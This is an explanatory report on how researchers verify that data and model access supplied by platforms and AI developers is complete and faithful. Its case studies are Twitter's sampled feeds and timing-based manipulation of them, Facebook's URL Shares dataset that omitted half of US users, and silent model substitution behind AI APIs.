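# Checking That Research Access Supplied by Platforms and AI Developers Is Complete and Faithful

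## Why research can fail when the company studied supplies the evidence

Research on social media platforms and commercial AI models often relies on evidence from the company being studied (the provider). A political scientist who wants to know what voters saw on Instagram before an election needs records that Meta holds. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime needs answers from a model that runs on its developer's servers. If the provider's material is incomplete or wrong, a researcher can publish a false finding even when the research method is sound.

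### How outsiders get platform data

Platforms supply data in three main ways. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's program request data from the platform's servers, such as every public post that contains a given word. A prepared dataset is a file that the platform's staff extract and hand over. In a joint study, the platform's staff work with academics, run the queries or experiments inside the company and pass on the results.

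Some of these channels have closed. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In the European Union, Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data, and most do so through a research API.

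Researchers can see only what the API returns, not the database behind it. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report that Meta lets programs query its Content Library only inside a closed computing environment and caps them at 1,000 queries a week. When a post is missing, the API gives no error code or reason. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields in the data Instagram sent to an ordinary user's browser and 100 in the response from Meta's research API. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks and reduced distribution, which are among the things a researcher would most want to study.

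Researchers can collect data without the provider's help by scraping, which means having a program read public pages as a visitor would, or through data donation, in which users hand over their own copies of what a platform showed them or recorded about them. Neither method fully replaces data from the provider. Researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) complained that scraping is poor at collecting older data and that platforms sometimes actively fight it.

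### How outsiders get access to closed models

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let outsiders send questions to the model through an API. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access and distinguish it from deeper access, which exposes some or all of the model's internal workings. They report that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access and often cannot verify the information they are given about the model.

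Before a model's public release, a few chosen testers receive snapshots, which are versions saved at particular points in its training. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI mentions early snapshots of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers also get versions with fewer safeguards, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the snapshot tested no longer resembles the public version.

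Researchers can also study a company's model through its fine-tuning service. The researcher uploads training examples, the provider trains a modified copy of its model on them, and the researcher questions the copy. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used OpenAI's service for its experiments on GPT-4.1. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, show how little a customer of such a service can see. They trained two openly available models on harmless general-purpose examples, and both became more likely to fulfill harmful requests. When they sent the same kind of examples to OpenAI's service, the resulting model became less likely to do so. OpenAI did not specify its training method, and its log listed a safety check before release of the finished copy. Most likely, the company had built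 safeguards into the service. That is responsible, as Fraser and colleagues acknowledge, but it left them unable to say much about how fine-tuning itself affects a model's safety.

### Completeness, fidelity and four faults

Whether a study can rely on supplied material depends on the material's completeness and fidelity. Completeness means that the material includes everything the provider said it would supply. Fidelity means that the material matches what it represents, either the platform's real records or the model the provider names.

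Whether the supplied data is complete depends on what was promised, and the provider often decides what to promise. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Digital Services Act never defines "data". During consultation on the detailed rules, Amazon and Booking.com argued that the word should cover only quantitative datasets. Meta's follower thresholds show how much such a definition can exclude. Bekavac and Mayer recorded the posts that Instagram recommended to a test account during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 49.35% of them came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, the cutoff that Meta then applied for full research access. A researcher could therefore have received everything Meta promised and still lacked almost half of the posts recommended to this account. Meta later lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers, which would have excluded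 11.45% of the same posts, and then to 100, which would have excluded 2.47%.

Supplied material can go wrong in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Omission: promised material is absent. A platform promises all public posts from March and delivers none from the last weekend.
- Error: the material is there but wrong. A table gives a video 4,000 views when the platform's servers counted 40,000.
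- Selection: every item is genuine, but the choice of items misleads. A platform offers a "typical sample" of political posts and draws it only from posts that its moderators had already approved.
- Substitution or silent alteration: the answers do not come from the named model as the researcher knows it. A researcher requests a company's largest model, and a smaller one answers under its name.

Omission makes the data incomplete, while errors and substitutions make it unfaithful. Selection makes the sample as a whole unrepresentative, even though checking each post against the platform's records would find nothing wrong.

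In silent alteration, unlike substitution, the named model still answers, but the provider has changed how it answers without telling the person who asked. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists where such changes can happen. The provider may retrain the model's weights or store them at lower numerical precision. It may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text). It may also adjust the filters that screen questions and answers, or the rules that route each request. A stricter filter can change a study's results even when the weights stay the same.

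### Fault and intent

None of these faults shows that a company acted deliberately. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines substitution to include a provider using another model "intentionally or unintentionally". A company might swap in a smaller model to save money, or its servers might send requests to a different version when the requested one is overloaded, and the customer would see the same thing in both cases.

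Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had two episodes of this kind. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31, 2025. Two other bugs were degrading answers on other models and machines at the same time. Anthropic attributed the complaints to infrastructure bugs alone. The second episode, in the spring of 2026, involved both deliberate changes and a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes. The company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and explained this to users inside the product. It also shipped a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to reduce the quality of the code. Because the changes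 reached different users at different times, they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce it.

In both explanations, the provider gives details and admits mistakes, which makes them more credible. But customers had no server logs of their own to check them against. The claims of sabotage that followed the hidden limits in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are about intent, which can't be determined from strange answers alone.

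### What a fault shows up against

A file with missing rows can look the same as a complete one. To find the gap, someone has to compare the file with a reference, which is a separate record or model copy that shows what should have been there. Even obvious faults are found by comparison with outside knowledge. A dataset with no posts from Texas looks suspicious only because the reader already knows that people in Texas use the platform.

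The most direct reference is a fuller record of the same thing, such as a complete archive that a researcher can compare with a sample. If there is none, another release by the same provider may be enough, since two counts of the same activity should agree. Such a comparison revealed that Facebook's link-sharing dataset omitted half of US users. A third kind of reference is what users see, which researchers can capture with test accounts, scraping or data donation. For an AI model, the best reference is a copy of the weights, which lets the researcher run the named model on other machines and compare its answers with the provider's.

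A reference is independent to the extent that the suspected fault could not also have affected it. Two files produced by the same faulty query will match exactly. Comparing the research dataset with a public report compiled by a different team is a good way to catch a programming error in the dataset, but a poor way to catch a company-wide decision to hide something. The comparison is also less reliable if the provider can tell which items the researcher will compare. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognize well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one.

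Even an independent reference has flaws. Bekavac and Mayer's software stored each post when the platform delivered it to the test account, so the record did not depend on the research API. But they gathered the Instagram posts between July and November 2024 and queried the research APIs between March and June 2025, by which time some users could have deleted their posts. Meta's research tool also gives posts different identifiers from the ones on Instagram, so the researchers had to match the records by other means and check doubtful cases by hand. A failed match can look like a withheld post. A mismatch therefore shows only that two records differ, and researchers need to investigate further to learn which is wrong and why.

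### Why a model is harder to check than a dataset

A researcher can save a dataset, share it with a skeptical colleague, and compare it again years later, exactly and row by row, when a better reference becomes available. The main obstacles are contractual. Meta sends researchers lists of posts that have become unavailable and requires them to delete their copies. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available from its API. These rules protect users who delete their posts, but they also destroy part of the evidence that a later check would need.

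Researchers who study a language model through an API receive only its answers, not a file they can keep, and the answers vary by chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, so the same question can produce different replies. Most APIs have a setting called temperature, and replies can still differ when it is set to zero, even though the model should then always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

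The answers varied because a server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token the model chooses. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to use a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

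A difference between one answer from the endpoint and one from the reference therefore doesn't prove that they are different models. An auditor has to collect many answers from each and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. When Fraser and colleagues ran one safety test five times on a single unchanged model, the scores varied enough that a researcher who ran it only once could have reached a different conclusion by chance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also asks evaluators to report the tools, safeguards, reasoning setting and budget along with the model's name, since each can change the result.

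The model behind an endpoint can also change from one request to the next. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat", a model name on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's API, referred to a succession of models over nineteen months, with ten documented releases. None of the nine providers they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering requests was the one covered by the provider's published safety evaluations. An API response may include a model's name, but that name is the provider's own claim.

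Researchers disagree even about whether a model's name identifies one fixed version. *MC-CXR* (2026), a test of how well AI models read chest X-rays, treats "claude-opus-4-7" as a label that Anthropic could reassign to a different version. Abraham and Bucknall, relying on Anthropic's documentation, take names of that form to refer to one fixed snapshot. The *MC-CXR* researchers received no permanent version identifier from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. For one experiment, they therefore reran the baseline alongside the new condition, so that a change in the model since the earlier run would not be mistaken for an effect of the experiment.

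A researcher who lacks a closed model's weights may have nothing to check the endpoint against except its own earlier answers. Those answers can reveal that something changed, but not whether the endpoint served the right model to begin with, and they lose most of their use once the provider retires the model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it on January 14, 2027. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports experiments on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights are public. After that date, anyone with enough computing power can still rerun the Qwen experiments, but nobody will be able to retest the GPT-4.1 results unless OpenAI makes a special arrangement.

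## Twitter's free sample compared with its full record

Twitter gave researchers two free live feeds of public tweets. The filtered feed, often called the Streaming API, delivered tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or accounts. The Sample API took no search terms and delivered about 1% of all public tweets. Twitter also sold the Firehose, a feed of every public tweet, but most researchers could not afford it. Anyone with the Firehose could run the same query on it and on the filtered feed, then count the tweets missing from the filtered feed.

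The filtered feed was capped at 1% of all tweets being posted at that moment. If a query matched less than that, the researcher received every match. Above the cap, Twitter dropped some matches and did not explain how it chose which ones. inkdroid's *Streams* (2019), a blog post that draws on copies in the Internet Archive, recounts that Twitter's help page gave the 1% figure in April 2012 but by early August mentioned only a "streaming cap".

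### What the filtered feed left out

Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, ran the same query on Twitter's full Firehose and its free filtered feed from December 14, 2011, to January 10, 2012. They searched for tweets about Syria using hashtags such as #syria and #homs, a rectangle on the map around the country, and one activist account. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free feed 528,592. On an average day, the free feed contained 43.5% of the tweets in the Firehose. Its coverage was lower on days with more matching tweets.

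To separate the effect of a small sample from that of an unrepresentative one, Morstatter and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each day's Firehose data, each as large as that day's free feed. They compared the hashtag rankings from the samples and the feed with the Firehose ranking, using Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is (C − D) / (C + D). C is the number of hashtag pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. For the ten most used hashtags, the random samples scored very high, while the free feed's scores were erratic and sometimes negative. With several hundred hashtags in the ranking, the two did about equally well. A researcher looking for the day's top hashtags would therefore have done better with a random sample of the same size.

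The topics differed too. Morstatter and colleagues used a standard program that groups words into topics according to which ones occur together. On four of the five days they examined, the random samples reproduced the Firehose's topics significantly better than the filtered feed did.

They also mapped who retweeted (reposted) whom. One day of free data would have let a researcher identify, on average, 53 of the 100 users retweeted by the most people. This number ranged from 36 to 82 across days, and pooling all 28 days raised it to 73. The team did not repeat this analysis on random samples, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from skewed selection and how much from having fewer tweets.

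The free feed included 90% of the tweets that carried a location. The researchers attributed this high coverage to the map rectangle in their query. Coverage was only 39% for tweets located outside the rectangle.

The comparison showed that the filtered feed was skewed as well as incomplete, but the data covered only one subject in one month, over the Western holidays. The comparison also could not have revealed tweets that Twitter withheld from both feeds, because the Firehose was Twitter's own product.

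### Checking the feed without buying the Firehose

Most researchers could not repeat that comparison. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, proposed using the free Sample API as the reference instead. Their method counts a single hashtag's tweets over time in both the filtered feed and the Sample API. Because the feeds differ in size, it standardizes each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then draws 100 new samples from the Sample API's tweets to estimate how much the counts would vary by chance. If the filtered feed's standardized count for a period is more than three standard deviations from the average of those samples, the method flags that period as biased.

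They tried it on #believemovie, one of the most used hashtags on August 5, 2013. The filtered feed understated a burst of activity between the tenth and eleventh hours of the day and overstated later bursts. A researcher could then drop the flagged hours or buy the full data for only those hours.

The method needs a popular hashtag, because a rare one may not appear in a 1% sample in a given hour, which leaves nothing to compare. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu replied that queries about rare hashtags seldom reach the cap anyway.

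More seriously, the method works only if the Sample API is itself random. The three researchers checked this against four hours of full data on Syria and found that the Sample API's hashtag rankings looked much like those from true random samples. But their formal test ruled out only the possibility that the rankings in the two sources were unrelated, and many skewed samples would pass it.

Asking a colleague to collect the same data would not have revealed whether the sample was skewed. In Svensson's *Streaming API* (2009), a thread in a developers' discussion group, a Twitter engineer explained that everyone on the free sample received the same tweets. Results from the filtered feed were also nearly identical. When Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu ran 194 identical queries from the United States and Austria, the median overlap between the two countries' results was 97.6%. This was good evidence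 that Twitter did not favor American researchers, but both countries could still have received the same skewed sample.

Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, built a nearly full record for free. They split one large query by keyword and language into eight or twelve narrower ones, so that each stayed below the cap almost all the time, and merged the results. Over two weeks in October 2019, a single query for words common in cyberbullying returned 60.4 million tweets, while the split queries returned 114.5 million. They checked the merged record against half an hour of Firehose data and found it essentially complete.

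Wu and colleagues used this record to check the notices that Twitter sent whenever it dropped tweets from the filtered feed. The notices gave a running count of undelivered tweets. The count was accurate, with a median error below 0.05%, but researchers could not tell from the notices which tweets were missing.

### A sample chosen by the clock

Twitter also disclosed the size of the Sample API but not how it selected the tweets. It told developers when it cut the free sample from 5% of all tweets to 1%. In the 2009 thread, a developer asked whether Twitter picked the tweets uniformly at random, and the engineer's next reply didn't explain the method. Users had only Twitter's word that the sample was random until Kergl, Roedler and Seeber (2014) worked out how Twitter selected the tweets in *On the endogenesis of Twitter's Spritzer and Gardenhose sample streams*.

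Twitter selected tweets for the free sample by their arrival time. When a tweet reached one of Twitter's servers, the server gave it an ID number that encoded the arrival time to the millisecond. Tweets that arrived from millisecond 657 through 666 of any second went into the sample. That window covers 10 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so the sample contained about 1% of tweets. People can't time a tweet to the millisecond, so the selection was close to random for tweets sent by hand.

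A computer program can do far better, because the delay between sending a tweet and its arrival is fairly steady. The program posts a tweet, reads the arrival time from the ID that Twitter returns, calculates the delay and adjusts when it posts the next one. In *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?*, Morstatter, Dani and colleagues (2016) measured an average delay of 171 milliseconds. With that delay, a tweet sent at millisecond 490 arrives at 661, in the middle of the window. In five trials of 100 tweets each, an average of 82% of their timed tweets entered the sample, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

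*Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that timed tweets could distort research based on the sample. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the researchers sent 2,000 timed tweets with the hashtag #trump from 100 accounts they had created. Of these, 1,222 appeared in the sample, quadrupling the hashtag's apparent activity. An analyst who assumed that each sampled tweet represented 100 real ones would have inferred about 120,000 extra tweets. The tweets were also full of cheerful words, and the sample's score for positive emotion under that hashtag rose tenfold. The researchers used a single office computer for the whole experiment. Afterwards they deleted the tweets and published the IDs so that others could remove them from their data.

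Someone can manipulate the sample this way by having accounts post at particular moments, so that Twitter's software copies their tweets into the research feed. This doesn't require breaking into Twitter's systems or getting help from its staff. Checking the tweets one by one would not reveal the manipulation, because each tweet is genuine. Paying for more data was unlikely to help, since Twitter also chose its 10% samples by millisecond, including the one it sold to businesses.

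Deliberate cheating seems to have been rare. Among the 1,000 most active accounts in two months of sample data, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter found five likely cheaters, all promoting clickbait websites. Accidental timing patterns probably distorted the sample more. For example, an automated account that posts the temperature every ten minutes sends each tweet at the same point within a second. If that point falls inside Twitter's sampling window, the sample contains far too many of the account's tweets. Otherwise, it may contain none.

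To demonstrate this, the researchers built an account that posted every 42 seconds. None of its 4,512 tweets entered the sample, although a random 1% draw would have picked about 45. A random draw would miss them all with probability 0.99⁴⁵¹², or about 2 in 10²⁰. Extrapolating from 11 accounts, the researchers roughly estimated that between 1.3 and 2.2 million automated accounts were over-represented by accident.

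By 2019, the millisecond at which a tweet was posted also affected whether Twitter dropped it from the filtered feed. In the cyberbullying data, Wu and colleagues found that the feed kept every tweet from millisecond 657 but only 6% of those from millisecond 550. One account that posted mostly at favored milliseconds ranked 50th by number of tweets in the full record and 15th in the feed. Both free feeds favored tweets from around millisecond 657, so an account that posted then would have looked more active than it was in both. Comparing the two feeds could have missed this distortion, which makes the method less reliable, at least for 2019.

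Nothing in this evidence suggests that Twitter meant to mislead anyone. Selecting tweets by timestamp takes little computation and lets separate servers make the same choice without communicating. It was still a fidelity fault, because researchers used the feed as a random sample and it was not one. While the rule was secret, they could not correct for it or judge which of their findings it affected. Publishing it would have helped both researchers and manipulators. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter suggested that Twitter instead draw a random number for each arriving tweet, a procedure that a company can describe in full without making the result predictable to outsiders.

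### The Academic API and the end of free access

Twitter's later Academic API let approved researchers search the whole archive back to 2006 for free and retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the API's results were complete.

The team began with a positive control, a test whose correct result is known in advance. They used ten accounts to post 3,400 tweets containing a random 42-character string, then searched for the string. The Academic API returned all 3,400 tweets, immediately and again a day later. Researchers can run this test on any research API that covers their own posts, and it would be useful on TikTok's, where videos have gone missing. But a small test can't show much about completeness under heavy traffic or for old material, so the team also needed a larger reference.

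The researchers had an old 10% sample, which contained 165,267 tweets about 20 waves of online outrage between 2011 and 2014. When they searched for the same episodes in March 2022, 90,908 of those tweets were missing from the results. They then requested each missing tweet by its ID and used Twitter's error messages to find out why it was missing. Users had made 24,209 of the tweets private, and 66,278 no longer existed. The other 421 were still public, so the search had missed them. They made up about 0.6% of the old tweets that were still available. Twitter's paid Premium API returned fewer tweets than the free API for the same searches, 774,485 compared with 799,033.

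The researchers could make this check because the error messages distinguished deleted tweets from tweets that the API had failed to deliver. Researchers cannot run the same test on Meta's research API because it gives no reason when a post is missing.

Even complete access to what remains on a platform leaves out posts that people once saw but that have since disappeared. Of the tweets that Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues collected seconds after posting, 6.1% had disappeared within a day and 10.8% within ten days. For tweets at least a month old, they estimated the share still available after *d* days as 0.40 × e^(−0.0017*d*) + 0.46, which gives about 68% after a year. A study that compares 2012 with 2022 will therefore make 2012 look less active than it was, and a study of online abuse may mostly measure what Twitter's moderators failed to remove.

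Searching too early caused a different gap. About 3.5% of the tweets that the API returned after a day had been missing when the team searched ten seconds after posting. Most of the missing tweets had arrived early in a second, at millisecond 41 on average, and Twitter's servers had probably not finished indexing them. The researchers recommended that Twitter make users wait 15 or 20 seconds. They acknowledged that their tests broke Twitter's terms of service, which forbade users to probe its systems.

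In September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, 80 scholars used the Academic API to record one full day of tweets. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group divided the day into 86,400 one-second searches and ran each one ten minutes after the tweets appeared. They collected 374,937,971 tweets from about 40 million accounts. The record leaves out anything that users or moderators removed in the first ten minutes, but it gives later researchers a baseline from before the sale.

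A year later, nobody could have made such a record for free. According to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023), the company ended free access in February 2023, introduced paid tiers in March and then began cutting academics off. In *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*, Stokel-Walker (2023) counted more than 17,500 academic papers since 2020 that had relied on the platform's data. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported a survey that found more than 100 projects affected.

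In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Pingen (2025) notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms also barred researchers from collecting public posts independently, so they could not build their own reference dataset without breaching those terms.

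## Facebook's link-sharing dataset that left out half of US users

The largest dataset Facebook gave researchers was URL Shares, a file the company prepared that counts how many people saw, clicked and shared web links on the platform. Researchers had no equivalent of Twitter's Firehose for Facebook. For about nineteen months, the dataset's US figures covered only half of the country's Facebook users, and nobody outside the company noticed.

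### What Facebook released

Facebook promised the data in July 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. A new academic consortium, Social Science One, would vet the researchers. In February 2020 the company announced that 60 researchers at 30 universities were getting access (Nayak, 2020, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact*). King and Persily, the consortium's two heads, described the dataset in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* as more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links that people had shared between January 2017 and July 2019.

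*Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) describes two tables of data. The first describes each link, including the country where people shared it most and any rating by Facebook's outside fact-checkers. The second counts the people who saw the link or interacted with it, broken down by month, country, age and gender. US counts are also broken down by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages each user followed and scored from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative). One row might give the number of conservative-leaning American women aged 18 to 24 who saw, clicked or shared a particular article in January 2018. The view counts were the main attraction because platforms rarely disclose how many people saw something.

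Facebook declared two changes it had made to protect privacy. The first was random noise, added to every count so that nobody could work out what one person had done. *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023) gives the standard deviation of the noise, σ, as 14 for shares and 2,228 for views. The 95% margin of error for a sum of *n* rows is 1.96 × σ × √*n*. A single row listing 5,000 viewers is therefore almost useless, since the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 9,400. The sum of 10,000 such rows is 50 million, give or take 437,000, an error of less than 1%.

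The second change limited the dataset to links that at least about 100 different users had shared with the privacy setting "public". Facebook wanted to keep out links that people pass to a few friends, such as those to family photo albums and personal payment pages.

Researchers could work with the data only on Facebook's servers and could not take a copy away. In May 2021, Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner found more records than the published description listed (*Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, 2021). Because they had never saved an earlier version, they could not verify what Facebook had changed.

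### The missing users

On September 10, 2021, Facebook told about three dozen researchers on a monthly call that the US data was wrong. The company had left out every user with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021) reports that Social Science One had shared the flawed data with at least 110 researchers and that dozens of papers relied on it. Data from other countries was unaffected. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Facebook said on the call that only about 30% of those using the dataset relied on the US part.

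The omission was serious because Facebook had said that the data covered all users. The US users who remained in the dataset were also more interested in politics than the average user, because it included only those who followed enough political pages to get a political score.

The researchers had little chance of noticing the omission by looking at the dataset alone. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) notes that the dataset does not give the number of individual users, either in each category or overall. With counts for each category, anyone could have added up the US ones and seen that the total was about half of Facebook's US users. Cody Buntain, a member of the consortium, told the Post that richer data would have let researchers find the error sooner through routine checks.

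Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the omission by comparing the dataset with Facebook's first Widely Viewed Content Report, published in August 2021. That report ranks the 20 links, domains, pages and posts that the most US users saw in their feeds during a quarter and gives the number of viewers for each. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, and Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* both say Giglietto found that the two did not match. He told Facebook, which contacted the other researchers the following month.

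The comparison worked because both sources count people who saw a link, so their figures for popular links should be similar. The declared noise was too small to explain a large gap. One link's US views over three months are spread across a few hundred rows, and by the formula above, the noise in their sum would be less than 100,000. If 40 million people had seen the link, leaving out half of them would lower the count by about 20 million.

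### Facebook's explanation

Facebook's spokeswoman, Mavis Jones, blamed "a technical error" and said the company had "proactively" told the affected researchers. That is true of most of them, but Facebook acted only after Giglietto had reported the problem. The company apologized by email for the inconvenience and said correcting such a large dataset would take weeks.

The fault could have come from one ordinary mistake, a query that sorted users by political score and discarded anyone whose score was blank. Such a query would have dropped exactly this group and left data from other countries intact, since Facebook calculated the score only for Americans. Facebook did not publicly confirm this explanation.

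The researchers on the call reacted differently. Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired the consortium, said all data has errors, though this was a big one. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor who had founded it with him, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community" and said it showed the need for regulation. Others said they had lost months of work, and at least one worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. No evidence for that has come out, and the error made one important result look worse for Facebook than it really was.

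### The reference was a selected release too

On August 18, 2021, Facebook published the report that exposed the error. It was meant to answer critics who said that inflammatory political content dominated the platform (Bond, 2021, *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It's Rife With Disinformation*). The report's lists did look harmless, with recipes and cute animals doing well.

Two days later, the New York Times' *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* revealed an earlier edition, covering January to March 2021. It drew on internal emails and a copy of the report. The most viewed link in the report, seen by nearly 54 million US accounts, was a Chicago Tribune article about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The Tribune article was factual, but anti-vaccination pages had shared it widely. A page run by The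 Epoch Times, a newspaper that has promoted conspiracy theories, was the 19th most viewed page, with 81.4 million viewers. According to the emails, executives debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem and then shelved it.

Facebook confirmed most of this. WHYY's *Facebook's most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine* reports that its spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged on August 21 that the company had held the report back. He gave a milder reason, "key fixes to the system we wanted to make", but also admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Facebook then decided to release the report. Nobody disputes that the company withheld the first edition, but it is less clear what the fixes were and how much they mattered compared with the fear of bad publicity. Most of the top 20 links in the withheld edition were nonpolitical,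 so publishing it would have changed the impression less than the headlines suggested.

The choice of which quarter to publish did little harm for Giglietto's purpose, because it did not change how many people saw a link in that quarter. The report would have failed as a reference only if its own counts had left out the same users, and evidently they had not. Someone using the report to judge what Americans generally saw on Facebook would have had more reason to worry about the choice of quarter.

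The report's rankings also depended on what Facebook chose to count. Facebook ranked websites by how many different people saw a link to them, so a site that appeared thirty times in one person's feed counted once. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared the report with feeds recorded from The Markup's own panel of Facebook users. Facebook's method produced a similar top 20 on the panel data, but when The Markup counted every appearance in a feed, many sensationalist and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

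The report also contained errors. The correction log in the *Widely Viewed Content Report* from Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since October 2021) lists a bug that sometimes caused email addresses to be counted as links, which may have inflated the viewer counts for the domains of common email providers. In 2022 the company also changed how it counted links, and for one edition it published the old and new lists side by side. A mismatch between the research data and an early edition could therefore have come from an error in the report.

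### How far the published results moved

A team that had already been checking the dataset for a different problem produced the clearest measure of the damage. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, estimated the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news, defined as 624 websites that earlier researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. They compared the dataset with a nationally representative panel run by the market research company Nielsen, which recorded every web address its members visited on a desktop computer. Clicks from Facebook were recognizable because Facebook adds a tag to the address.

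The note appeared in July 2021, about six weeks before Facebook's announcement. Facebook then gave the team early access to the corrected data, and Allen and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Addendum to: Research note*. The figures are for December 2018.

| Share of clicks | Nielsen panel, all links | Facebook dataset, before correction | Facebook dataset, after correction | Nielsen panel, only links also in the dataset |
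|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

Restoring the missing users lowered the fake-news share from 10% to 7%, so the excluded users must have clicked on fake news much less often. If they made no more clicks in total than the other users, at most about 4% of their clicks went to fake-news sites. The original note's main conclusion, that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news, still held, but the exaggeration was about threefold instead of fourfold. A team at Facebook ran the same analysis and got matching results.

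The last column shows a sign of the error that was already in print before the correction. Allen and colleagues had tried to reproduce the dataset's figures by keeping only the Nielsen links that were also in the dataset. This gave 7% fake news, while the dataset itself gave 10%. The three-point gap had raised the question of whether the panel's lack of mobile phones, or something else, was responsible. The gap disappeared after the correction. It had come from the missing half of US users, although an unexplained difference of that size is easy to attribute to imperfections in the two sources.

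Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner presented their paper on August 27, 2021. Two weeks later, they added a warning to its first page that the results covered only the half of US users who had political scores, and that the way those people use Facebook might affect the findings. They planned to redo the analysis with corrected data.

The missing users mattered more for some of their findings than for others. They had reported that more conservative users saw more potential misinformation. That finding compared only people with political scores, who were all in the data. They had also reported that older users saw more of it than younger ones. That comparison and every total in the paper were meant to describe US users generally, so they could change once the missing users were included.

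### The cut-off everyone knew about

Facebook had disclosed from the start that it left out links below a 100-share cut-off, but the omission could still mislead. Most users of the dataset worried about the noise, which has a known size and averages out. The cut-off introduces a bias that remains after averaging, because links that people share publicly differ from links that people only click.

In Allen and colleagues' comparison, which used a random sample of 1,000 links from the Nielsen panel, Facebook's dataset included 84% of the fake-news links, 50% of other news links, and 23% of everything else. The 84% figure probably rests on only about 25 links, but the pattern makes sense because publishers of fake news want readers to share it, while people seldom share the advertisements they click on.

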